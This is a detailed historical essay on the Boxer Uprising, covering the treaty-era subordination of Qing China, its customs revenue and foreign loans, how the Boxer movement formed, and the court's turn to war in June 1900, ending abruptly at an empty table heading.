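# The Boxer Uprising, the Eight-Nation Intervention and the Boxer Indemnity

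## China under foreign treaties before 1900

The Boxer Uprising was an armed movement against Christians and foreigners in north China that began in 1898 and grew into open war in the summer of 1900. The Boxers, or Yihetuan, were village groups who practised martial arts and spirit possession. In June 1900 the Qing court, the central government under the Empress Dowager Cixi, sided with them, and Boxers and government troops besieged the foreign legations (diplomatic missions below the rank of embassy) in Beijing. Eight states sent armies: Japan, Russia, Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Austria-Hungary. They took Beijing in August. On 7 September 1901 China signed the Boxer Protocol with eleven foreign states and agreed to pay an indemnity of 450 million taels of silver, with interest, over 39 years.

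By 1899 China had lived under treaties with foreign states for almost sixty years. It still had its own emperor, officials and armies, and apart from a few ceded places no foreign state ruled it. But the Qing had gradually lost, through these treaties, the right to decide several matters that governments normally decide. This is subordination, in which a government loses power over its territory, revenue, law or armed forces but remains formally sovereign. In China it had gone furthest in revenue and law.

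### What the Qing could no longer decide

The treaties fixed China's duties on foreign trade at about 5 per cent of the value of the goods. China could not raise them without the consent of the treaty powers, which did not agree to an increase until 1901. Most duties were a fixed weight of silver per unit of cloth, tea or metal, so when the prices of goods in silver rose, the real rate fell below 5 per cent. Foreign importers could also pay an additional half-duty to send their goods inland free of the local transit taxes that Chinese traders paid.

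Under extraterritoriality, a foreigner in China answered to his own consul rather than to a Chinese court. A Chinese merchant with a claim against a British firm had to bring it before a British court, under British law, and a Chinese magistrate who caught a foreigner in a crime had to hand him over. Foreign states also held concessions in several of the treaty ports, the cities that China had opened to foreign trade and residence. These concessions were districts with their own councils, police and local taxes, and many Chinese lived in them too.

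Each treaty also had a most-favoured-nation clause, so whatever China granted to one power it granted to the others. The treaty China signed after losing its war with Japan is a clear example. In the USC U.S.-China Institute's *Treaty of Shimonoseki, 1895*, an annotated English text, Article 6 opened four more cities to the Japanese and let them build factories in every open port. Goods from those factories were exempt from the same internal taxes as imports. Because of the most-favoured-nation clauses, British, German and American firms could now build factories on the same terms.

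The treaties affected village life. After 1860, Western missionaries had the right to travel and preach in the interior, and Chinese subjects could practise Christianity without punishment, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures' history of the uprising. French Catholics gained most. Converts remained Chinese subjects without extraterritorial rights, but a convert in a land dispute could turn to his missionary, who could turn to his consul or minister, and the local magistrate knew that gunboats backed them. Some converts refused to join in village festivals or resisted taxes. The gentry, the degree-holding families who led local society, saw the missionaries as rivals for authority.

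### The Maritime Customs

Foreigners also assessed the duties. In September 1853 rebels drove the Chinese customs collectors out of Shanghai, and in 1854 foreign inspectors took over temporarily so that trade under the treaties could continue. The arrangement worked, and local Qing officials kept it after the rebels had gone. It grew into the Maritime Customs, which from 1861 reported to the Zongli Yamen (Tsungli Yamen), the new office for foreign affairs in Beijing. Robert Hart, a former British consular official from the north of Ireland, became its Inspector General in 1863 and was still in charge in 1900.

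The customs service was a department of the Chinese government with a foreign managerial staff. In an 1864 instruction, reproduced in Horowitz's *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949*, Hart insisted that his men belonged to "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service" and must behave accordingly. They had to learn Chinese to keep their posts and win promotion. Hart alone decided promotions and transfers.

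When a foreign ship came in, customs staff assessed the duty on its cargo and reported the sum to Beijing. The merchant paid the duty directly into a Chinese customs bank. Horowitz argues that separating assessment from collection left less room for corruption and gave the central government a firmer hold on this revenue than on any other.

The offices that collected the older taxes kept their own books. The native customs, run by Chinese officials, taxed goods carried in junks. Under the salt gabelle, the state licensed merchants to sell salt in fixed districts and taxed every load. In the 1850s, provincial governments added the likin, a tax on goods moving along roads and rivers. Much of this money stayed with the collectors or the provinces, and Beijing often knew only what its governors chose to report.

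Customs duties were the one Chinese revenue that a banker in London or Berlin could measure. The Customs printed its returns, its chief was British, and it worked in ports where foreign warships could call. Over its whole life, from 1854 to the early 1950s, the service delivered between a third and a half of the revenue of China's central authorities, according to the summary of Hans van de Ven's *Breaking with the Past*. That range spans a century and several governments, so it is only a rough guide to 1899. Before 1895 the court had borrowed sparingly against the customs, for instance to pay for the reconquest of Xinjiang in the north-west. Until the revolution of 1911 the Customs counted the duties but did not hold them, so creditors relied on the court to pay over the money.

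### Silver income and gold debts

China had no single coinage for large payments. Merchants weighed silver, and the unit of weight, the tael, varied from place to place. In Chongqing (Chungking) alone, they used at least ten different taels and three qualities of silver. The Customs needed a common measure, so it kept its accounts in the haikwan tael ("customs tael"), about 38 grams of silver. This was a unit of account and was never minted, so merchants paid the equivalent in local silver. The Treasury in Beijing used a slightly lighter unit, the kuping tael, and the indemnity of 1895 was stated in kuping taels.

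Europe and, from 1897, Japan kept their money on gold. A loan in pounds was therefore a gold debt, and China had to buy a fixed number of pounds with silver to repay it. At three shillings to the tael, a payment of £1 million cost about 6.7 million taels. If silver fell until the tael bought two shillings and sixpence, the same payment cost 8 million. Silver had been falling for a generation, and the haikwan tael dropped from a little over five shillings in 1890 to about three in 1899.

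When silver fell in value, China's debt became more expensive to repay. A government would normally raise its tariff in response, but China could not. Most of its duties were fixed weights of silver, so it still collected the same amount of silver on each bale of cloth.

### The indemnity to Japan and the loans that paid it

In the peace treaty of April 1895, China agreed to pay Japan 200 million kuping taels, cede Taiwan (Formosa) and the Penghu islands (Pescadores), and give up tribute from Korea. China also ceded the Liaodong (Liaotung) peninsula in southern Manchuria, but Russia, Germany and France made Japan return it. China paid Japan another 30 million taels for its return.

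The treaty set out eight instalments over seven years, with 5 per cent interest on the unpaid part. Japan would waive the interest if China paid everything within three years of ratification. Japanese troops held the port of Weihaiwei in Shandong (Shantung) as a guarantee until China paid, and they could leave early only if China pledged its customs revenue for the rest. China therefore had good reason to pay quickly, but it had far less than 230 million taels available, so it borrowed abroad three times.

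| Loan | Amount | Interest | Term | Pledged revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1895, French and Russian banks | 400 million francs (£15.8 million) | 4% | 36 years | Maritime Customs |
| 1896, British and German banks | £16 million | 5% | 36 years | Maritime Customs |
| 1898, British and German banks | £16 million | 4.5% | 45 years | What was left of the Maritime Customs; likin and salt likin in seven districts |

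The banks, and through them their governments, competed for this business. Russia and France were the first to win some of it. The Hongkong and Shanghai Banking Corporation and the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank then agreed to share any later business. The British and German governments encouraged this agreement because they did not want Russia and France at the centre of Chinese finance.

*Kaiserreich China*, an entry in a German securities handbook with prices up to the end of 1910, lists the terms of the later two loans, of 1896 and 1898. China could not repay either loan early, nor convert the 1898 loan to a cheaper one if interest rates fell. It thus cleared a seven-year debt to Japan by taking on debts to European bondholders that would run into the 1930s and 1940s. In January 1910, thirteen years into repayment, China still owed £12.8 million of the £16 million loan of 1896.

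By 1898 customs revenue alone could not secure a third loan, so the bankers required additional revenues. China pledged the general likin of eastern Zhejiang (Chekiang), the Shanghai area and the ports of Suzhou and Jiujiang, and the salt likin at Yichang and in districts of Hubei and Anhui. Under the agreement, Hart was to supervise the administration of these taxes. Provincial governments had depended on this money, but foreign creditors now had first claim to it. If a fall in the silver exchange rate made the security inadequate, China had to pledge more revenues at once, also under Hart's supervision. The lenders had foreseen the exchange risk of a debt in gold and left all of it with China.

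Spread evenly over their terms, the three loans together cost about £2.6 million a year, or between 17 and 18 million haikwan taels at the 1899 exchange rate. The Customs took in about 27 million taels that year, so roughly two-thirds of China's best revenue was already committed before the Boxer indemnity. This excludes two smaller gold loans of 1895, totalling £4 million at 6 per cent, which were also secured on the customs.

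The loans also changed the Customs. Francis Aglen, who later succeeded Hart, wrote that in 1895 the loans came and "we became a foreign interest", though the Chinese government's interest still came first (quoted in Horowitz).

### The scramble for concessions

Until 1897 the powers had mostly wanted trade and privileges. In November 1897 a German squadron landed troops at Jiaozhou Bay (Kiaochow), on the coast of Shandong, using the murder of two German missionaries as a pretext. China and Germany signed a treaty in March 1898. In its opening lines, the Chinese government presents the agreement as proof of its "grateful appreciation of the friendship" that Germany had shown it.

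The text is in *Treaties and Conventions with or Concerning China and Korea, 1894-1904*, a collection by Rockhill (1904), an American diplomat who helped to negotiate the settlement of 1901. Germany received both sides of the entrance to the bay for 99 years, and China agreed not to exercise sovereignty there. A zone of 50 kilometres around the bay stayed Chinese, but German troops could move freely through it and China needed German consent to issue any ordinance there. Other sections gave Germans two railway lines through Shandong, mines within 30 li (about 15 kilometres) of the track, and the first offer of any work in the province for which China wanted foreign capital, staff or materials. Germany never published these sections, so Rockhill had to take them from unofficial versions. The German navy governed the leased land and hoped to make it a "model colony", according to German History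 in Documents and Images' *An “Unequal Treaty”*.

The other powers sought leases within weeks. On 27 March Russia leased Lüshun (Port Arthur) and Dalian (Talienwan) for 25 years, at the tip of the same peninsula it had made Japan return. The convention stated that the lease did not affect China's authority, but it barred Chinese troops from the territory and put Russian officers in charge of governing it. Russia could also link the two ports to the railway it was already building across Manchuria. France leased Guangzhouwan (Kuang-chou Wan) in the far south for 99 years. In June Britain leased the land behind Kowloon, opposite Hong Kong, for 99 years, and in July it leased Weihaiwei, which the Japanese had left once China paid the last of the indemnity.

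Spheres of influence surrounded these footholds. In each sphere, one power claimed first call on railways, mines and loans. The claim usually rested only on a Chinese promise never to cede the region to any other state. France obtained such a promise for the island of Hainan in March 1897 and another in April 1898 for the provinces bordering French Indochina. Britain obtained one for the Yangzi (Yangtze) valley on 11 February 1898, and two days later China promised that the Inspector General would be British for as long as British trade was the largest. *China*, an article in New Zealand's Manawatu Herald on 26 February, reported both promises and the coming £16 million loan, and described the promises as a victory for the British prime minister. The likin pledged for that loan came largely from the Yangzi valley.

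Chinese officials still governed and taxed nearly all of Shandong and the Yangzi provinces, so these arrangements did not amount to partition, the division of China into territories under foreign rule. But because the government had promised one region after another to different foreign powers, many educated Chinese expected partition within a few years.

### The reform of 1898 and the refusal to Italy

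One response to foreign pressure was to reform the state quickly. Between June and September 1898 the Guangxu Emperor, Cixi's nephew, issued many edicts on the advice of Kang Youwei, a scholar who wanted China to follow Japan's example. They ordered modern schools and a university in Beijing, new subjects in the civil service examinations, a state budget, and the abolition of paid offices that had no duties. Officials who stood to lose their posts appealed to Cixi. Some of the reformers, afraid that she would step in, tried to persuade an army commander, Yuan Shikai, to surround her with his troops. On 21 September she took back control of the government and confined the emperor to an island in the palace grounds. A week later the court executed six reformers. Kang escaped with British help and his ally Liang Qichao with Japanese help, which added to Cixi's distrust of foreigners. She cancelled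 most of the edicts but kept the university.

Early in 1899 Italy, which had no foothold on the Chinese coast, demanded a lease of Sanmen Bay in Zhejiang like the one at Jiaozhou. The Zongli Yamen refused and sent the Italian note back. Italy threatened to use its warships in Chinese waters, and the court ordered its coastal commanders to resist a landing. Britain had given Italy diplomatic support on condition that it did not use force. The affair helped bring down the Italian cabinet, and Italy dropped the demand before the end of the year.

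Italy was the first European power since the war with Japan whose demand for territory China had refused without losing the territory. It was also the weakest of the claimants, with little trade in China and no ally ready to fight for it, so the outcome was poor evidence of how Germany or Russia would react to a refusal. Still, officials at court who had argued for standing firm could cite it as a success, and they had no other recent case to cite.

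## How the Boxer movement formed and spread

In 1899, while the court was rejecting Italy's demands, villagers in western Shandong were already attacking their Christian neighbours with swords and spears. The movement grew unplanned out of several local quarrels, some decades old, in counties several days' walk apart.

### Lawsuits, bandits and a temple

The plain where Shandong meets Jiangsu, Henan and Zhili (Chihli), the province around Beijing, was poor and prone to floods, and magistrates had little control over it. Villages built walls against bandits and fought each other for land and water. R. G. Tiedemann explains in his chapter of Bickers and Tiedemann (2007), *The Boxers, China, and the World*, that Catholic priests won lawsuits for converts, exposed false accusations against them and protected them from greedy clerks and landlords. Weaker families joined the church to get this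 help. One Jesuit conceded that freedom had gone to some converts' heads and that people who had been oppressed were now oppressing others. In March 1899 the court gave the Catholic clergy official standing, so that a bishop could deal with a governor as an equal and a priest with a magistrate.

In Caozhou (Ts'ao-chou), in the south-west of Shandong, landowners had organised the Big Swords Society in the mid-1890s to fight bandits. Its members swallowed charms and practised a drill that they believed would harden their bodies against blades. Yuxian (Yü-hsien), the prefect of Caozhou, was glad of their help. But some bandits claimed to be Catholics to escape punishment, and the campaign against bandits gradually became a feud with the church. In 1896 the Big Swords attacked Catholic property on the Jiangsu border. Yuxian executed several leaders and let the followers go home. Across the border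 in Xuzhou, French Jesuits obtained apologies and indemnities from the local officials, which made the Jesuits look like even better protectors.

On the night of 1 November 1897, armed men broke into a mission house in Juye county, also in Caozhou, and killed two German priests, Richard Henle and Franz Nies. They were probably looking for the resident missionary, Georg Stenz, who was sleeping in another room. No one established for certain who the attackers were. Besides seizing Jiaozhou Bay, Germany made the court pay for new churches and dismiss Li Bingheng, who had governed Shandong, so every official in the province now knew that he could be dismissed if a missionary was killed. According to Purdue and Sebring's *The Boxer Uprising I*, nearly a thousand attacks on converts and foreigners followed the German expansion.

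The Boxers' slogan, "Support the Qing, destroy the foreigners", came out of a dispute over a temple in Liyuantun (Li-yuan-t'un), a village in a detached piece of Shandong that lay inside Zhili. In 1869 the village's Catholic families received the site of the temple to the Jade Emperor, the highest god of popular religion, and they later put a church there. The other villagers sued, but French diplomats backed the priests, and after more than twenty years the Catholics still had the site. In 1897 the villagers who had lost the dispute attacked the church with the help of Zhao Sanduo, a teacher of Plum Flower boxing with a large following. They attacked again in the spring of 1898. Other Plum Flower teachers did not want their school involved, so Zhao's men renamed themselves Yihequan, or "Boxers United in Righteousness". They used the slogan when they rose again in October 1898. Government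 troops put the rising down, but other groups picked up the slogan because those who used it could claim to be loyal subjects rather than rebels.

The ritual came from further east. Around Chiping, people known as Spirit Boxers called down gods to cure illness, and they treated many people after the Yellow River broke its banks in August 1898. Paul Cohen's *以人類學觀點看義和團* (1998), a Chinese article about his book *History in Three Keys* (1997), describes the Spirit Boxers as mainly healers until the winter of 1898–99, when they turned to rituals against swords and bullets as fights with Christians became more frequent. During 1899 they too began to call themselves Yihequan. Their best-known leader, Zhu Hongdeng, was by most accounts a wandering healer who refused payment, though Elvin (1979), in *Mandarins and Millenarians*, calls him a rich man.

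Zhu's followers fought the army in October 1899. After a local Boxer group in Pingyuan county plundered Christian houses, the magistrate arrested some of its members, and the rest asked Zhu for help. On 18 October soldiers defeated the combined force at Senluo Temple. By then the Boxers had begun to use the name Yihetuan, "Militia United in Righteousness", at a time when village militias were legal but boxing sects were not.

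### How a man became a Boxer

Cohen quotes Xie Jiagui, whom historians interviewed in Chiping in 1965, when he was 86. The teacher wrote the recruits' names, their village and how many there were on a sheet of red paper. Xie and five others then knelt, burned incense and each asked for a god. Xie asked for Sun Bin, an ancient strategist, and others asked for Liu Bei or Zhang Fei, heroes of the Three Kingdoms wars. Farm boys already knew these gods from village operas. By Xie's account, a man became a Spirit Boxer once the god entered his body, and was then safe from blades and bullets and unafraid to charge.

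A hostile Chinese writer whom Elvin quotes described something closer to hypnosis. The teacher drew a circle on the ground, had the recruits stand in it with their eyes shut, and murmured spells into their ears. He taught those who fell down and sent the others away. The boys then fought one another as if drunk, and when the teacher slapped them on the back they woke and remembered nothing. Elvin suggests they may have swallowed a little mercuric sulphide, but his only evidence is that witnesses described red eyes and foaming mouths.

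Chinese villages had long had spirit mediums. Cohen points out that a medium was a specialist who went into trance to help clients, whereas the Boxers went into trance together, and each wanted protection for his own body at least as much as for his village or the dynasty. A village with no gifted individual could therefore still have Boxers if it had a visiting teacher and some open ground, and the pupils could soon teach others.

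Bullets killed Boxers from the beginning, but for a long time the deaths did little to weaken the belief in invulnerability. Believers blamed them on the dead man's insincerity or greed, or on a woman who had polluted the ritual. In a July 1900 article, partly reprinted in Chinese Martial Studies' *A Girl Who Lived with Monkeys*, the missionary Llewellyn Davies reported that Catholics had killed ten or twelve Boxers in one fight near the provincial capital. The survivors' faith grew stronger when they discovered that the dead had eaten forbidden food beforehand. According to an old follower cited by Cohen, the Boxer leader Cao Futian told his unarmed men at Tianjin (Tientsin) to pick up sorghum stalks, which he said would turn into real guns at the front. Cohen also notes that the Boxers' enemies reasoned similarly. Catholics in south-eastern Zhili believed that the Virgin Mary had appeared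 above their church and saved them. In Tianjin, though, as the deaths mounted in the summer of 1900, families began to curse the Boxer masters to their faces.

Each group belonged to a village or neighbourhood and chose its own leader. In Taigu, Shanxi (Shansi) province, one group finished its training and asked the village elders, "Now whom shall we kill?" Neighbouring groups combined at times, and Davies described leaders sending cards from one training ground to the next with the place of an attack and the number of men wanted. But nobody commanded the whole movement, which made it hard to stop. A historian told HistoryNet that "there was nobody to lock up". When the army executed Zhu Hongdeng in December 1899, groups he had never met kept drilling.

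The Boxers found recruits easily in the spring of 1900, when the ground was too dry to work and young farmers were idle and running short of grain. Discharged soldiers and jobless canal boatmen also joined. Many Boxers were teenagers, and a witness in Tianjin saw boys of eight or nine go into battle with swords. Girls had their own groups, the Red Lanterns, who claimed to fly at night and set fire to houses in the foreigners' home countries.

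### Yuxian and Yuan Shikai in Shandong

Yuxian was governor of Shandong for most of 1899. In 1896 he had found that executing a few leaders and sending everyone else home worked, and he tried the same method with the Boxers. After Senluo Temple he removed the magistrate who had called for troops and the officer who had led them, because he thought they had provoked a fight with ordinary villagers. His soldiers still captured Zhu Hongdeng. Many foreigners believed that Yuxian had created the movement himself. Isaac Headland, an American professor in Beijing, wrote in June 1900 that Yuxian had given the Boxers swords and that his own son was reportedly a member. Elvin thinks it likely that Yuxian encouraged the Big Swords to rob and frighten Chinese Christians without killing them, in the hope that foreign governments would act only for their own citizens. This is a guess based on what the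 Big Swords said about him, and it fits awkwardly with his execution of their leaders in 1896. He was certainly lenient, and in December 1899 foreign diplomats had him removed.

His successor was Yuan Shikai, the commander who had failed the reformers in 1898. Yuan arrived with about 7,000 modern troops. Within weeks Boxers killed a British missionary, Sidney Brooks, and Yuan executed the men he held responsible. The court warned him to be careful with the rest, and in January 1900 it told all officials to distinguish bandits from people who practised boxing to defend their villages. Yuan interpreted this order as narrowly as he could. He banned boxing grounds, threatened to confiscate the property of anyone who hosted them, and held village headmen accountable for their young men. When the court ordered the provinces to arm the Boxers that summer, he ignored the order and used his army against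 them.

Brooks was the only foreign missionary the Boxers killed in Shandong. Yuan deserves much of the credit for this, but perhaps not all, because many Catholics there lived behind walls. At Poli, an old mission centre, a few sentries on the corner towers could hold off a crowd. Elvin dates the Boxers' move north from the Liyuantun area to early 1899, almost a year before Yuan arrived. They therefore already had groups in Zhili by the time he closed Shandong to them, which casts doubt on the common claim that he drove them there.

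No governor took a similar approach in Zhili. The Boxers showed off their skills at country markets and moved towards the railway south-west of Beijing. On 12 May 1900 they killed dozens of Catholics in the village of Gaoluo. Ten days later they ambushed and killed Colonel Yang Futong, who had come to arrest them. On 27 May they occupied the walled city of Zhuozhou, then tore up track and burned stations. In June they were in Beijing. A resident of the capital wrote that every street had once had a single Boxer altar and now had three or four, sometimes six, and that rich families and princes were setting up their own.

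### The rival explanations

Missionaries had intervened in lawsuits all over China since the 1860s, yet only western Shandong and the nearest part of Zhili produced the Boxers. Elvin compared the places where the movement began with the places where its supposed causes were strongest, and found a mismatch. Shandong had about 62,000 converts in 1901, roughly 0.2 per cent of its people. Qingzhou, the most Christian district, had more than 6,000 converts but saw only moderate trouble, and the Boxers never touched about half of the mission districts. Elvin's map leaves out some Catholics in Caozhou, so the mismatch is a little smaller than the map suggests. Missionary privilege explains the Boxers' choice of targets much better than it explains where the movement began.

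The foreign seizures of land fit the timing of the Boxer movement better than its location. The slogan of October 1898 appeared within a year of the German landing. But the two districts where Elvin thinks the movement began were about 150 miles from the nearest foreigners who were not missionaries, and foreign soldiers had never entered them. On the coast, where people had seen German troops, villagers fought them in 1899 without becoming Boxers. The seizures probably mattered inland because priests could now get more from frightened magistrates. But Tiedemann warns against treating the missions there as an instrument of German policy, since French Jesuits and Italian Franciscans worked on the same plain and Catholic communities had existed there since the seventeenth century.

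Economic decline had hit much of the area where the Boxers were first active. The Grand Canal, which carried tax rice from the Yangzi valley to Beijing, ran through these districts. The Yellow River wrecked the canal when it changed course in the 1850s, steamships then took over much of the rice, and in 1897 a railway put the carters and porters at the canal's northern end out of work. One of the Boxer leaders in Tianjin, Zhang Decheng, was an unemployed canal boatman. Cotton was almost the only crop that brought farmers cash, according to Purdue and Sebring, and foreign competition was spoiling the market for it. But the decline had been going on for decades, so it does not explain why the uprising came in 1900. It also did not produce Boxers everywhere along the canal. In northern Jiangsu, which was full of famine refugees in 1899, the Big Swords recruited many men but stayed quiet in 1900.

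The weather matches the timing best. The flood of 1898 came just before the Spirit Boxers multiplied, and the drought of 1899–1900 accompanied their spread across the plain. Boxers themselves made the connection on a poster in Taigu, in which a god told Catholics and Protestants that they had abandoned the gods and their ancestors and that heaven was withholding the rain in anger. Cohen finds the same reasoning in the Old Testament, in Elizabethan England and in nineteenth-century Botswana, where people blamed a drought on the baptism of a famous rainmaker. Henrietta Harrison, who studied central Shanxi for Bickers and Tiedemann, provides a good objection to this thesis. She notes that a far worse drought in 1877 caused no particular hostility to Christians there, although Catholics had lived in the area for two centuries. Drought alone was evidently not enough. By 1900 people had also heard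 of a ritual that was supposed to help, and of Boxers elsewhere who were killing Christians and going unpunished.

Elvin concludes that the Boxers arose where they did because only that area combined floods, a failing canal, discharged soldiers and a population prone to panics. In the summer of 1897, rumours that foreigners were sending out hypnotists to steal children had already led to lynchings across almost the same area. His argument is plausible but hard to test because it rests on a single region. It also explains the movement's origin better than its growth. The prosperous Shanxi plain had no ruined canal, yet Boxers killed more Christians there than in Shandong.

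### Sect or militia

Historians also disagree about what kind of organisation the Boxers came from. In 1899 a Zhili magistrate, Lao Naixuan, argued that they descended from the White Lotus, a family of secret sects that had rebelled against the Qing a century earlier. If he was right, the Boxers started as enemies of the dynasty and later changed sides. The British scholar Victor Purcell spent much of a 1963 book trying to establish when they did so, but he found no convincing evidence and put this down to the secrecy of such societies. The American historian George Nye Steiger had instead proposed in 1927 that the Boxers began as an official militia sponsored by the provincial government.

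There is some evidence for tracing the Boxers to anti-dynastic sects and some for tracing them to the local militia. Sectarians with their own magic had rebelled in the Liyuantun area in the 1860s, and in 1898 the governor of Shandong suggested enrolling Zhao Sanduo's boxers in the militia. But Esherick's *The Origins of the Boxer Uprising* (1987) rejects the sectarian origin and explains the movement by the region's social conditions and popular culture. Villagers were already familiar with spirit possession, martial arts and the gods of opera, and could combine these without a sect to teach them. This explanation fits the timing better, because the Spirit Boxers' ritual was only a few years old and they were loyal to the dynasty from the time their slogan first appeared. It also separates them from the Big Swords, a disciplined group under landowners that the state had already suppressed.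 Elvin, writing before Esherick, held that the Big Swords marched north and merged with the boxers of the Liyuantun area.

The Boxers called themselves a militia mostly to gain legal cover. Harrison shows that Boxers in Shanxi marched under banners with the name of their village and asked magistrates for grain, boots and weapons, as a real militia would. In Taiyuan county their leader, a labourer who hauled coal in winter, sat in the magistrate's chair while the magistrate knelt in front of him.

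### The dead

The Boxers' victims were overwhelmingly Chinese. The usual estimates are about 30,000 Chinese Catholics and 2,000 Chinese Protestants, compared with some 190 Protestant missionaries and family members and nearly 50 Catholic priests and nuns. The foreign figures are fairly secure because the missions knew their own staff by name. The Chinese totals are much rougher because, although churches recorded their martyrs, nobody kept a comparable list of the others whom Boxers killed as suspected Christians or spies. In Tianjin, some Boxer masters claimed to see a cross on a convert's forehead that was invisible to everyone else. Many of those who died there were not Christians, and neither was the first person Boxers killed in central Shanxi. Origins' *The Boxer Rebellion*, a short university history, gives a civilian toll of up to 100,000, but this covers the whole conflict, including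 people killed by foreign troops.

Most of the Christian dead lived in northern Zhili, Shanxi and Inner Mongolia, outside the area where the movement had begun. Harrison traced the killings in Shanxi village by village and found that Boxers mostly attacked Catholics in other villages, while the Catholics' own neighbours often hid their women and children. Of 533 people the church listed as martyrs in the area, only eleven were converts, and the rest had been born Catholic. The choice of targets also followed older rivalries. Guchengying, where Boxers killed more than a hundred Catholics, was one of the most powerful villages on the local irrigation system and paid 21.9 per cent of the system's repair costs. The attackers came from Nanchengjiao, a village with little say over the water.

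Many Catholics fought back. Fifteen fortified places in south-eastern Zhili held out through the summer, mostly under the direction of their priests. At Zhujiahe the defences failed and the attackers killed many hundreds of refugees. In the Shanxi village of Sanxian, Harrison writes, women splashed the attackers with holy water, hoping to expel the gods inside them, and men shot from the roof of the church. After three days the church fell and the Boxers killed several hundred people.

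The most famous killings took place in July 1900 in Taiyuan, the capital of Shanxi. Yuxian had become governor of the province in March. According to the story that Protestant missions later spread, he lured 44 foreigners, missionaries and their families, to his official residence and personally supervised their execution. Roger Thompson, in Bickers and Tiedemann, questions this account. He argues that Protestant writers modelled it on Foxe's *Book of Martyrs*, and he describes a city in panic at rumours that armed Catholics were about to attack. China was also at war by then, and Yuxian was trying to keep order in his province. Harrison, in the same volume, still counts the execution of the foreigners among Yuxian's acts. The foreigners were certainly killed, but it is uncertain how far he planned and directed their deaths. Chinese officials also had their own reason to blame him when they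 negotiated compensation, because doing so spared them from asking how many villages had taken part.

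## Why the court joined the fight and the southern governors stayed out

The Boxers claimed to be fighting for the Qing, but the court did not accept them as allies until June 1900. Between January and June it changed its policy towards them several times. When the court joined the war, the governors of the rich southern provinces refused to take part.

### From the January edict to the killing of Sugiyama

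In early January the court expressed sorrow for the murder of Brooks and promised firm measures. On 11 January it issued its edict distinguishing village boxers from bandits. Edwin Conger, the American minister in Beijing, sent both texts to Washington. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers, with subjects of correspondence*, an index to the American diplomatic papers of 1900, summarizes his dispatches. The summaries show that diplomats thought the edict cancelled the promise.

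Cixi had a practical reason not to ban all boxing. A ban would have made outlaws of a great many villagers who claimed to be loyal to her dynasty.

She was also quarrelling with the foreign ministers over the succession. On 24 January she named an heir apparent, the 14-year-old Pujun (P'u Chun), and Conger expected the Guangxu Emperor to abdicate soon. The ministers, who sympathised with the emperor, did not congratulate her. Pujun's father, Prince Duan (Tuan), hated foreigners and now had a personal reason to want them gone.

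In late January the American, British, German and French ministers demanded that the court disperse the Boxers and the Big Swords. They repeated the demand in March with Italy's support, and Conger asked Washington for a show of naval force. The Zongli Yamen issued orders against the Boxers but left out the Big Swords, and it refused to publish a decree in the *Peking Gazette*, the official bulletin. A ban finally appeared there in April, but within days the court issued another decree that again distinguished lawful volunteers from dangerous societies. The ministers had obtained the wording they wanted, but their pressure made any action against the Boxers look like obedience to foreigners.

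On 31 May about 430 foreign sailors and marines arrived to guard the legations, with the court's reluctant consent. Conger reported on 4 June that Chinese soldiers sympathised with the Boxers and that the court's senior ministers disagreed about policy. Prince Duan and the grand councillor Gangyi wanted to use the movement against foreigners. Prince Qing, who headed the Yamen, and several officials who had dealt with foreign governments wanted to suppress it. Cixi sent Gangyi to persuade the Boxers around Zhuozhou to disperse. He failed and advised her against using troops.

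The British admiral Edward Seymour left Tianjin for Beijing on 10 June with a force that grew to about 2,000 men. Conger reported the next day that the Chinese government had refused permission for more guards. Cixi had just put Prince Duan in charge of the Yamen. On 11 June Sugiyama Akira, a secretary at the Japanese legation, went out to meet the expected troops, and General Dong Fuxiang's Gansu soldiers killed him at a southern gate of the city. No one has produced an order for the killing. The court publicly expressed regret and blamed bandits.

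On 13 June the court ordered its commanders to stop any more foreign troops from reaching the capital. Cixi had good reason to fear Seymour's column. In 1860 she had fled Beijing with the court as a British and French army approached, and the army had then burned the Summer Palace. She could not know that Seymour intended only to protect the legations.

### The council meetings of 16 to 19 June

Cixi summoned the princes and senior officials on four successive days from 16 June. The fullest account of these meetings comes from Yun Yuding, an official who attended but wrote his narrative about ten years later. Older English books also drew on the diary of Jingshan (Ching-shan), supposedly a Manchu courtier. Historians now regard the diary as a forgery by Edmund Backhouse, the Englishman who claimed to have found it.

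On the first day Yuan Chang, a member of the Yamen, told Cixi that the Boxers' magic did not work. She replied that even if magic was unreliable, the government could rely on the hearts of the people, and that without them it had nothing. Her argument was political and did not require her to believe in invulnerability. Both parties knew how popular the Boxers were around Beijing, and attacking them while foreign troops approached could have turned the capital's people against the dynasty. Leaving them alone was also plainly risky. That same day Boxers set fire to a shop selling foreign medicine, and the flames destroyed much of the city's richest commercial district.

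Cixi put off the choice. She sent two officials to turn Seymour back and ordered Ronglu, who commanded the northern armies, to protect the legations. She also told Gangyi and Dong Fuxiang to enlist young, fit Boxers as soldiers.

### The supposed ultimatum

By Yun's account, Cixi opened the meeting of 17 June by announcing that the powers had made four demands. The powers wanted to assign the emperor a place to live, collect all of China's revenue and control all its military affairs. She did not read out the fourth, that she hand power back to the emperor. She said the powers had started the aggression and asked, if the dynasty must perish, "why don't we fight to the death?" The court then ordered the provinces to send troops to Beijing.

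The powers very probably did not send any such demand. Their ministers in Beijing had almost lost contact with their governments, and the American secretary of state, John Hay, had told Conger on 10 June that the United States had no policy in China except to protect American interests. Nobody has found a copy of the demand in a foreign archive. The court did not repeat the story where it would have been most useful. In the decree of 21 June it complained of a demand for the Dagu (Taku) forts, which guarded the river approach to Tianjin, but did not mention revenue or the army. In a later edict, which the Chinese minister passed to Hay on 11 July, it blamed the legation guards and the fleet at Dagu.

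Yun wrote that a grain official in Jiangsu had sent the document to Ronglu by night, and also that Prince Duan had ordered a clerk to forge it. Duan had a motive, because the demand to restore the emperor would have angered Cixi more than anything else and threatened his son's succession. But Ronglu opposed the war, so he was an odd person to deliver Duan's forgery. The official may instead have passed on a rumour from Shanghai, where foreigners were openly talking of restoring the emperor.

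Cixi could still have believed the document, because foreigners already supervised part of China's revenue and a demand for the rest would have seemed a plausible next step. Its effect is less clear, since the court had ordered its army to block Seymour four days before she read it out.

### Dagu, Ketteler and the decree of 21 June

The foreign naval commanders had meanwhile demanded the surrender of the Dagu forts by 2 a.m. on 17 June. The American admiral, Louis Kempff, refused to join them because he thought he had no authority to start a war. According to *Taels I Win* (2024), an episode of the podcast The History of the Twentieth Century, the forts opened fire an hour before the deadline, though in Chinese accounts the ships fired first. Foreign troops held the forts by morning. The news travelled slowly because Boxers had cut the railway and telegraph.

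| Date | Event | What the court knew |
|---|---|---|
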